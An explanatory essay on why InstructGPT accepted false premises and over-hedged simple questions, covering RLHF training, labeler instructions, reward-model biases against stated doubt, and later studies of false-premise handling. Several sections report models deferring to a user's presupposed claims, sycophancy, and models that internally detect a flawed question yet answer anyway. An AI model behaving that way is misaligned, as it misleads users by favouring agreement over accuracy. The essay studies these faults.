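# Why InstructGPT accepted false premises and over-hedged simple questions, and whether later chat models still do

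## What OpenAI reported about InstructGPT in 2022

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on examples and judgments from people. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and the extra training taught it to follow instructions. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 27, 2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike announced that the models were now the default on the company's API, through which outside developers use its models. They said this was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) to a product.

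Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT made large gains over GPT-3 but still made "simple mistakes", including two in how it answered questions. It sometimes accepted a false premise, which is something untrue that a question takes for granted. It also over-hedged when one answer was fairly clear, and either declined to commit to an answer or obscured it with qualifications.

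"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives one example of InstructGPT accepting a false premise and one of it over-hedging. The first prompt was "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories. It said that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, while others connect it with refuelling the body after a demanding activity, or with a new sensory experience that breaks the meditator's routine. The reply ended by saying that no hard scientific evidence supports any of these theories, and that each person must decide why eating socks is important to them.

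Ouyang and colleagues classified this as a false-premise error, but it also shows over-hedging. The reply hedges at length about the reason for eating socks, and even mentions the missing evidence, but accepts throughout that there is a reason.

In the second prompt, which had no false premise, a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speeds. InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately because too many factors were involved: the size, weight and density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin, the distance between the two, and the velocity, which the user had already described as high. It then listed some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to "completely obliterating it". The researchers commented that the pumpkin would probably explode.

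OpenAI (2022) gave a third example in November 2022, when it announced ChatGPT and compared it with InstructGPT. Asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there and enjoyed his stay. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 before imagining the visit. InstructGPT's reply contained no hedge, so the two faults can occur separately. Companies choose launch examples that make the product look good, and one exchange doesn't show how often either model erred.

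### How OpenAI trained the model

Both of OpenAI's explanations refer to particular stages of training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write example answers or rank a model's answers. OpenAI used their work to train the model in three steps.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers from labelers for about 13,000 prompts. Most of these prompts also came from the labelers, since few early API users sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Imitation teaches the model what sort of text belongs after an instruction. GPT-3 often got this wrong. For example, given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories.

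The second step used rankings. On some 33,000 prompts, labelers put between four and nine answers in order of quality. Four answers yield six pairs to compare, and nine yield 36. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the scores so that the difference between two of them equals the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B, this means:

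P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers either one is one half. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. The reward model learns what labelers tend to favour. It has no separate score for truth, and combines accuracy, tone, length and caution into one score, to the extent that each influenced the labelers' rankings.

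The third step was reinforcement learning, which gives the whole method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It used about 31,000 prompts from API users, with no human answers attached. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the version produced by the first step, because a model trained only to raise a learned score finds ways to score well that people do not like. For the version it named InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to preserve older skills. This step teaches the model to apply what the reward model favours to prompts that no labeler has ranked, so a general preference among the labelers, such as one for cautious answers, can spread to those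 prompts too.

The training improved results on OpenAI's main measure, labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, labelers still preferred InstructGPT in 71% (±4 points). On closed-domain tasks such as summarizing a text, where the answer should contain only what is in the input, InstructGPT made up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

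Neither figure directly measures the two faults. A question about eating socks has no source text, so the closed-domain measure excludes it. The overall preference rate could rise steeply even if the model kept mishandling a rare type of question. Labelers also filled in a form for each answer. Ouyang and colleagues printed its twelve items, which include hallucination, harmful advice and expressing an opinion, but not accepting a false premise or hedging too much.

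### Two suspected causes and one remedy

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because few prompts in the training set contained any, and because their models "don't generalize well to these examples". They suspected that it over-hedged partly because they "instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", that is, to favour answers that admit the limits of what anyone knows. Labelers may then have ranked hedged answers higher, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. The researchers believed adversarial data collection could dramatically reduce both faults.

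OpenAI's team ran no experiment on these faults. They had noticed them while using the model, and wrote that it "sometimes" made such mistakes, without giving a rate. They chose the printed prompts to illustrate the mistakes but did not choose among the outputs, so the sock reply was not picked as the worst of several. It is not known how many other prompts they tried. They also published no count of the training prompts with false premises, so "few" is only an impression. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) summarizes a talk that Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, gave later that year. According to that summary, the model still made things up, "particularly when questions assume false premises", and still hedged inappropriately. This confirms that the team continued to regard the faults as real, but gives no further evidence of their frequency or cause.

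On OpenAI's account, training introduced the over-hedging but failed to remove the acceptance of false premises. GPT-3's replies to the same two prompts fit this account. GPT-3 also accepted the premise about eating socks, writing that whoever eats them tastes "the essence of enlightenment". It answered the pumpkin question without hedging, declaring that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. However, two prompts are barely evidence, and the researchers warned that they had not set GPT-3 up to answer questions.

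Scarce training examples alone cannot explain why InstructGPT accepted false premises. Over 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, such as French (though it often replied in English), and it could answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as good news about generalization. The explanation therefore depends on their other suspicion, that the skill of correcting false premises did not generalize, but they gave no reason why it should be different. One possibility is that answering a French prompt still means doing as the user asks, which the training rewarded throughout, whereas correcting a premise means declining to do quite what the user asks. Other researchers have since tested the scarcity explanation more directly.

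OpenAI's word "partly" leaves room for other causes of the hedging. In November 2022, OpenAI suggested a possible one when it attributed ChatGPT's wordiness in part to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". A list of theories about socks looks more comprehensive than a flat correction. The demonstrations are an unlikely source of the hedging. One prompt in OpenAI's published samples asks for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" people feel in the chest under stress. The labeler's answer immediately attributes it to muscular tension and the vagus nerve, while InstructGPT's answer opens with "a variety of factors" and never settles on one. If that sample is typical, the hedging entered after training on the demonstrations, during the rankings or the reinforcement learning, as OpenAI suspected. The sample doesn't show whether human raters favour hedged answers,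 and later studies at least partly contradict OpenAI's guess.

For the remedy, adversarial data collection, the researchers cited *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* by Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019). In this method, people deliberately write inputs that make a model fail, and the developers train the model on those failures. Dinan and colleagues applied it to a program that classifies messages as offensive or safe. They asked crowdworkers to "beat the system" by writing messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Then they retrained the classifier on those messages and asked the workers to attack the new version. They ran three rounds, with 1,000 messages in each.

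The method improved performance on hostile messages considerably but reduced it on ordinary comments. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of its flagged messages that are actually offensive. On the hostile messages from all three rounds, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on an equal number of offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a system. On the ordinary Wikipedia comments that the project had started from, F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds.

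This method is harder to apply to InstructGPT than the citation suggests. A message needs only a label of offensive or not offensive, which the worker who writes it supplies. A question with a false premise also needs a good answer, which someone has to write or choose from several. The plan for false premises is still clear. Some labelers would find more questions like the one about socks, ending the shortage of such prompts, and others would reward replies that correct the premise. The plan for hedging is less clear. If the cause is an instruction to reward humility, new prompts ranked under the same instruction would produce more of the same rankings. Labelers would need a different instruction, or a clearer account of when humility is out of place. The paper does not test the remedy on either fault.

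### The labeling instructions

OpenAI had a written rule about false premises. The guide for the final evaluations, in which labelers judged the finished models, defined a truthful answer partly by example. If a user asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the answer should refute the premise rather than say that the matter is "not totally clear". The sock reply fails that standard because it responds to a false premise with uncertainty.

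The same guide also told labelers to mark down long or rambling answers and to favour those that answer the question the user meant to ask. The excerpt OpenAI published does not include the instruction to reward epistemic humility, on which the whole explanation of hedging depends. The researchers mention that instruction only in passing, so readers cannot tell whether it was a mild reminder not to overclaim or a firm preference for doubt. The two would have had quite different effects on the rankings.

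OpenAI gave labelers different priorities for training and for the final evaluations. When producing training data, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks because, as Ouyang and colleagues explained, "this is what we really care about". OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, and its researchers settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues did not state whether the Clinton example, or any rule like it, was in force when labelers ranked the answers that trained the reward model.

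The gap matters because few people judged any given case. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one labeler rank most sets of answers. If false-premise prompts were as scarce as the researchers believed, the reward model learned to score them from a handful of individual judgments. Those judgments were mostly right but too few, as OpenAI suspected, if the premise rule applied. But if it did not apply, a labeler who put helpfulness first could reasonably have ranked a cooperative reply about socks above a blunt correction. The reward model would then have learned to favour accepting false premises, and collecting more such prompts under the same priorities would have made the problem worse.

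## Why models go along with false premises

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because its training prompts contained few of them. Later research supports two further explanations. One is that a model can have learned the fact that refutes a premise and still not use it when answering. The other is that models have learned from human conversation the habit linguists call accommodation, in which listeners usually accept what the speaker takes for granted. All three explanations could be partly right, but they point to different remedies. These are, in order, training on more prompts with false premises, prompting the model to check the premise, and changing what raters reward.

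### Too few examples

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that blatantly false premises rarely appear in ordinary text. People seldom ask what colour human wings are, for example. Instruction training then adds thousands of prompts for which the right response is to do as the user asks. A model that sees very few exceptions could learn to do as asked even when the premise is false.

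OpenAI reported that open questions, which ask for general knowledge, made up 12.4% of the prompts from API users. If the same share held for all 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, about 4,100 of them were open questions.

Estimates of how many questions contain a false premise come from other sources. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question beside its most upvoted reply and judged whether the reply exposed a false premise, and a third settled disagreements. They found false premises in about 25% of the questions. Many were honest misunderstandings, such as "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current. An estimate from real chats with AI models is lower, at 13%.

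At these two rates, roughly 530 to 1,030 of 4,100 open questions would have false premises. Both rates come from other groups of users, and OpenAI's early customers may have asked different things. The Reddit rate also depends on what counts as a false premise. According to Yu and colleagues, another team found only 10% in the same forum because it didn't count premises that a reply partly rejected. That rate would give about 410 questions.

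On this estimate, only 2% to 3% of the reward model's prompts were false-premise questions, but that is still hundreds of questions. The demonstrations probably contained far fewer. Only 1,430 of the demonstration prompts came from API users, and at the same rate, between 23 and 44 of those would have had a false premise. Labelers wrote the rest, and nobody has published how many of theirs had one.

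Hu and colleagues used FalseQA to measure how many examples a model needs. The dataset contains 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, written by twenty annotators. The annotators also explained what was wrong with each premise, then changed as few words as possible to make a matching question with a true premise. For example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in a request to list software he developed. The matching questions prevent a model from scoring well merely by recognising the style of a trick question.

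The researchers trained several models to label each question as tricky or true, and then to explain the false premise or answer the question. Their best results came from MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It rebutted 8.7% of false premises before this training, flagged 81.3% after training on 256 pairs of questions, and flagged 88.8% after training on all 1,187 pairs. The figures from before and after training aren't fully comparable, because the researchers found the early rebuttals by reading a sample of answers and later counted the label "tricky question". But a gain of over 70 points is too large to be explained by this change in method.

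After training on these questions alone (256 pairs), MACAW also labelled 23.9% of ordinary questions as tricky, when it had previously rejected none, and its answers to ordinary questions got worse. When a model trained on a narrow new task loses some of what it could do before, this is called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers therefore mixed ordinary questions back into the training, a technique called replay. The share of ordinary questions mislabelled fell to 1.8%, but the share of false premises flagged also fell, to 72.1%. With the full training set and replay, the model flagged 85.6% of false premises and mislabelled 1.4% of ordinary questions, but the reported accuracy implies that it mislabelled about 12% of the matched questions.

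If 256 pairs can do this much, InstructGPT's problem probably wasn't a lack of false-premise questions. But FalseQA supplied a written rebuttal for every false premise. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings, which favour corrections only if one of the ranked answers contains a correction and the labeler ranks it highly. The reward model could have learned very little from several hundred prompts if most of the answers accepted the premise. FalseQA's premises were also far easier to spot than the misunderstanding about power plants.

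### Knowledge that the model does not use

Hu and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that they equate with InstructGPT, whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. It answered that tiger eggs are larger. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it answered that they do not. Three other models of similar size, from different developers, gave similarly inconsistent answers. The researchers concluded that such models already have the knowledge and that training on rebuttals activates it. This would explain why a few hundred examples were enough, since they are far too few to teach a model about all the subjects in the test.

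*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more systematically on two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The researchers selected facts that each model stated correctly when asked, such as the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize (1921), and built questions around a false version (1920). On 4,004 such questions about films, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the true fact only 24.3% of the time. Lack of knowledge can't explain these failures, because the model had already stated the facts correctly.

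Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one word in a text to another. They replaced the false item in each question with a placeholder and recorded each head's activity. Then they ran the original question again, swapping in the recorded activity of one head at a time, and measured how much the true answer's score changed. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, affected the score much more than the rest, and they called these "false premise heads".

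Switching off five of these heads, about 0.6% of the total, at the false item raised the smaller model's accuracy on the film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. In the smaller model, switching off heads identified from questions about prizes worked nearly as well on questions about films, so the heads were not specific to one topic.

This is good evidence that the false words interfere with recall. It is weaker evidence that the model detects the falsehood and fails to mention it, because the method partly hides the false words from the model. The method also can't fix the problem by itself, since someone has to know which words are false before switching off the heads at those words.

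Evidence that models can detect flawed questions comes from models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that had no solution, often because a necessary condition was missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but they did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. When interrupted during failed attempts and asked why the problem couldn't be solved, the models could often explain.

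A problem with a missing condition differs somewhat from a false-premise question. A probe can also pick up a signal that plays no part in the model's answer. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this concern about probes by monitoring the signal and intervening during the reasoning to encourage the model to admit that the problem couldn't be solved. Correct admissions rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

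The internal signal is much weaker for mistakes that people make naturally. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from CREPE. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They had scored at least 0.97 on an older set of unanswerable questions, but a classifier that saw only the words of those questions reached 0.87. This means that much of the apparent recognition came from wording. When Wagner asked the models outright whether the premises were sound, four scored only 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth did worse than guessing.

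The unused-knowledge explanation therefore works best for premises like the one about socks, which contradict facts that any large model can state. For subtler errors, these small models often couldn't tell a false premise from a true one. Yu and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022. The systems they trained were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed, but struggled to judge whether the presupposition was true.

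### Accommodation

A model may accept a false premise even when it has the knowledge to reject it. People routinely accept premises without proof, because conversation would be exhausting otherwise. Someone who says "I have to take my dog to the vet" expects the listener to accept that the speaker has a dog. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) note in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that listeners are less ready to accept that the speaker has a penguin. A model trained on human writing may pick up this habit of accepting premises, and raters strengthen it if they reward helpful, cooperative answers.

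Accommodation differs from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to put what the user seems to believe or want to hear ahead of accuracy. Accommodation depends on how the question presents a claim. "Did voters discover that the party wants to abandon the euro?" is about the voters and takes the party's position for granted. A model could give an answer about the voters that the user dislikes and still accept the false claim about the party. A sycophantic model would also tend to agree if the user stated the claim directly.

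Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) compared direct and loaded questions in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. They used the positions of four German parties on 38 policies, taken from an official voting-advice tool. For each position, they asked direct questions ("Is it true that...?"), some with the correct answer yes and some no, and loaded questions that assumed the opposite of the party's real position. They asked every question three times in German, and people classified the answers to the loaded questions.

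GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its answers to loaded questions and rejected it in 38.1%. The rest were too vague to classify. Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted the premise in 64.1% of its answers and rejected it in 10.4%. Knowing the facts helped GPT-4o reject false premises, but not consistently. Even when it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise all three times in only 52.7% of cases.

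The direct questions help separate accommodation from a general preference for agreeing. GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but 63.6% when it was no. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to saving face, where people avoid contradicting others so as not to embarrass them. It also looks much like sycophancy. When a claim was false, GPT-4o contradicted it 63.6% of the time in direct questions but 38.1% in loaded ones. A preference for agreement would affect both kinds of question, so the further drop suggests that presupposing the claim has its own effect. The comparison is imperfect because the loaded questions were also more complicated, and the researchers did not analyse the answers they collected to loaded questions with true premises.

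Sieker and colleagues also studied implausible premises, asking about politicians giving speeches or performing magic shows at a rival party's conference. The results fit the penguin example. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these premises, more than twice its rejection rate for premises about party positions, while Mistral-7B rejected 2%. GPT-4o may have found the premises less plausible, as a human listener would, or it may have known more about the politicians. The two studies used different questions, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

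*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) varied the premise more tightly by adding an invented fact to school arithmetic problems that lacked the information needed for an answer. In one version the fact was useless ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio"), and in the other it supplied the missing number ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"). The useful version made four small and medium-sized open models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the question couldn't be answered. One model explained that the problem contained no financial information when given the useless fact, but calculated $42 without comment when given the price.

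Accommodation predicts this, since people accept a premise when that lets the conversation continue. However, Madiraju points out that the invented facts were unsupported rather than false, and that the models had no instruction to reject them. A pupil given the same problem would reasonably use the $3.

Models also seem better at judging whether an answer accepts a false premise than at avoiding the mistake themselves. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, asked GPT-4o and two small open models to judge whether earlier answers had accepted or rejected a false premise. Most of their judgments were more accurate than their own answers had been. But the prompt told the models which premise was false, which removed the hardest part of the task. The result shows that they can recognise a correction, but gives little evidence about whether they would notice that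 one was needed.

Sycophancy is another plausible explanation, either instead of accommodation or alongside it. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* attributes models' compliance with illogical medical requests to sycophancy, since the models had the information to challenge them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. Both explanations fit that result, because forceful wording signals a confident user, to whom the model might defer, and also pushes the claim further into the background of the question.

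The rule in OpenAI's labeling guide about answering the question the user meant to ask could have encouraged models to accept false premises. The rule makes sense for small mistakes. If someone asks about Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize, it is often helpful to discuss the prize he did win. But if the answer doesn't mention the error, the user may not learn of it, and labelers who reward such answers teach the model to interpret questions charitably instead of objecting to them. The guide also let a model invent background for requests such as writing an email to Socrates. Requests to generate text, many of them for stories or advertisements, made up 45.6% of API prompts, so labelers had many more chances to reward going along with a premise than to reward correcting a false one.

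This is an inference, because the guide was for the final evaluations and its Clinton example favours correcting the false premise. However, the inference is consistent with how labelers prioritized helpfulness during training.

### What the explanations predict about the remedy

If models accept false premises because too few of their training examples contain them, adding such examples should fix the problem. On FalseQA it largely did, as long as the training also included ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues noticed that the newly released ChatGPT already handled false-premise questions well, and suggested that its training data might have included some. Training has worked less well for subtle errors, which *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* describes as hard to identify and refute even for models trained to do so.

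If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, telling it to check the premise should help it correct false premises and still accept true ones. Wagner tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, with 240 questions from CREPE. The instruction raised the share of false premises the model challenged from none to 74%, but the model also challenged 57% of the questions without false premises. Madiraju asked a small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory questions.

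The same pattern appears in the older FalseQA results. With no examples in its prompt, text-davinci-002, an earlier instruction-trained GPT-3, flagged 98.5% of false premises, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 92% of the matched true ones. With two pairs of examples, it flagged 88% of the false premises and only about 38% of the true ones. An instruction mostly makes a model flag more premises of both kinds, whereas examples help it distinguish them. Using the model's internal signal also helps. When Wagner gave the checking instruction only for questions that a probe had marked as doubtful, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. The model had some of the knowledge it needed, but a general instruction was a poor way to get it to use that knowledge.

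If accommodation is the cause, adding examples will fail as long as raters still prefer cooperative answers, and rewarding corrections will work. FalseQA cannot test this, because its training added false-premise questions and made rebuttal the correct response at the same time. Its success supports accommodation as much as scarcity. The sock reply most likely reflects a combination of the explanations: the model had the relevant knowledge, but its training encouraged cooperation much more than objection. To test how much the labelers' priorities matter, researchers could have two groups of raters rank the same answers to the same false-premise questions, one group putting helpfulness first and the other accuracy, and then train a model on each set of rankings.

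## Whether human raters reward or punish hedging

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT over-hedged partly because labelers favoured hedged answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite bias in the preference data they examined, where raters were slightly less likely to choose answers that expressed doubt. The two accounts may be compatible, since the raters had different instructions and the answers hedged in different ways. The direction of the bias matters because reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

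### How training magnifies a small preference

Suppose labelers choose a hedged answer over an otherwise similar direct one 60% of the time. Since the gap between two reward scores is the log odds of preference, a reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the hedged answer higher by:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

During reinforcement learning, a number called β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training continued until the model struck the best possible balance between score and penalty, the probability of each answer would be:

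new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Training would therefore multiply the odds of hedging by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds by about e^20, or several hundred million. A model that initially hedged in one of every thousand answers would end up hedging in almost all of them.

Even a slight preference among labelers would noticeably change how often a model hedges. If labelers chose the hedged answer 51% of the time, the odds of hedging would rise about sevenfold, and a model that began by hedging in 10% of its answers would end up hedging in 45%. If they chose it 49% of the time, that share would instead fall from 10% to 1.5%.

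Real training stops far short of this optimum. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 256,000 of its own answers, and the model could learn only from those. Once it hedged nearly every time, the reward model would have few direct answers to score. The calculation also omits the pretraining term, which pulled InstructGPT back towards GPT-3's original training text. The exact factors therefore mean little, but the direction of the preference still determines which way training pushes the model.

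A larger penalty would have reduced this effect. At β = 2, a 60% preference for hedged answers would multiply the odds of hedging by only 1.2. OpenAI tried that value, but people rated the resulting model's answers poorly.

### Evidence that raters mark down doubt

Zhou and colleagues studied epistemic markers, phrases that state how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm 100% certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe". They counted markers of certainty and doubt in four datasets of paired texts, each pair with one text marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The fourth is called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, a name that suggests a model supplied at least some of its content.

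Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that expressed doubt. Phrases of certainty were also less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Raters seem to have slightly preferred answers that didn't mention confidence. By the calculation above, a preference of this size would cut the odds of expressing doubt by a factor of several hundred at the optimum.

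However, the texts in each pair also differed in other ways, and raters may have rejected some for being wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests of nine chat models on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject more of the doubtful answers.

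The researchers also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86. If these scores work like OpenAI's, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The datasets don't show nearly so strong a preference. Part of the gap may come from the test, because an answer that stops after "I think it's" is very different from the complete texts in the training data.

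Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a better-controlled test on five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model and the one then leading the reward-model benchmark RewardBench2. They took correct and incorrect answers to questions on subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and presented each with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score wrong answers higher without those words. Adding those words to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

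A good reward model might reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one. Fein and colleagues found and removed the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct wording in reward models. The models then favoured hedged wording on questions they got wrong and direct wording on questions they got right, so the penalty for doubt had largely been a response to wording. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so removing the penalty did little harm to their other judgments.

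Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in language models. They compared versions of GPT-3 from before and after RLHF, using prompts that mostly asked for an answer and a statement of certainty. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and which Hu and colleagues equated with InstructGPT, expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 changed in the same direction overall, although its smallest chat model still expressed doubt more often.

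These results cast doubt on OpenAI's explanation. If RLHF makes models express less uncertainty, it is hard to explain why InstructGPT hedged when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin.

### Different instructions

The raters' instructions may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's rankings with the paper, so Zhou and colleagues had to use data that other projects collected under different instructions. Raters who slightly dislike hedging may still rank hedged answers highly if their employer tells them to.

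Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to notice biases such as a bias against uncertainty. OpenAI had similarly told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspected that this instruction contributed to excessive hedging. The instruction was general, so labelers could apply it both to a disputed medical question and to the simple question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin.

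This would reconcile the two accounts if the instruction was strong enough to reverse the raters' usual preference. Neither paper compares rankings of the same answers with and without the instruction, so that remains untested in both.

### Stated doubt and vagueness

The two papers also describe different kinds of hedging. "I'm not sure" admits a gap in the speaker's knowledge, while "There are too many factors" implies that nobody could give a definite answer, so a speaker can say it and still sound well informed.

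InstructGPT's hedges about socks and the pumpkin were mostly claims that the question was complicated. Evans, Lin and Hilton noticed the same habit in 2022 when they compared several models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. InstructGPT often replied that it was "difficult to say definitively" whether something was true because it depended on several factors. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters instead opened many of its answers with "I'm not sure, but I can look it up for you". Anthropic had trained that version to act as if it had read a long prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. The contrast fits the idea that ranking discourages admissions of ignorance more than claims that a question is complicated, but two models from different companies are weak evidence.

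Raters have a practical reason to treat expressions of doubt differently from lists of factors. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw trivia questions with the openings of an imaginary AI's answers, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on 86% of the plain openings and 89% of those that expressed certainty, but fewer than 10% of those that expressed doubt. An answer that sends its reader elsewhere can easily seem unhelpful, even when that is the right advice, while a list of factors at least appears to give the reader something to use.

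Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested vagueness separately from doubt. They defined a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise might say that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. They used GPT-4o to produce a vague answer and a more specific one to each of 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing. Both versions were rewrites, so that traces of rewriting would not give one an advantage. They collected three human judgments on each pair and took the majority view.

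Four reward models and three AI judges favoured the vague versions much more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, worse than chance, even though they had been trained on preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A reward model could then learn to favour vague answers, even if people dislike them when they see a specific alternative.

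This partly reconciles the two accounts, since training can discourage "I'm not sure" while encouraging answers that avoid committing to anything specific. But in the experiment that found vague answers were favoured, the reward models favoured them and the human raters did not. This suggests that the reward model could have favoured some hedged answers more than the labelers did, and it doesn't support OpenAI's suspicion that the labelers themselves preferred hedged answers.

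The vague answers in this experiment also differ from the pumpkin reply, which was vague and explicitly claimed that nobody could know. Specialist research questions need detailed answers, so people had more reason to reject vague ones than they might in casual conversation.

### InstructGPT's scores on TruthfulQA

OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA include one rough measure of how often a model avoids answering, which is the share of its answers that are true but uninformative. The test has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and it puts replies such as "I have no comment" in that category.

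OpenAI tried a prompt that told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With automatic scoring, 81.5% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers were scored as true, but only 49.4% as both true and informative. By this measure, the model avoided answering about 32% of the questions. Most of this was due to the instruction, because when the prompt contained sample questions and answers instead, 71.2% of answers were scored as true and 68.9% as both true and informative.

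The table compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 and with a version trained only on the labelers' demonstrations, using the same results. It shows the percentage of answers rated true but uninformative for models with 175 billion parameters.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers | 3.3 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 34.4 | 40.8 | 32.1 |
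| Both | 19.6 | 64.6 | 29.5 |

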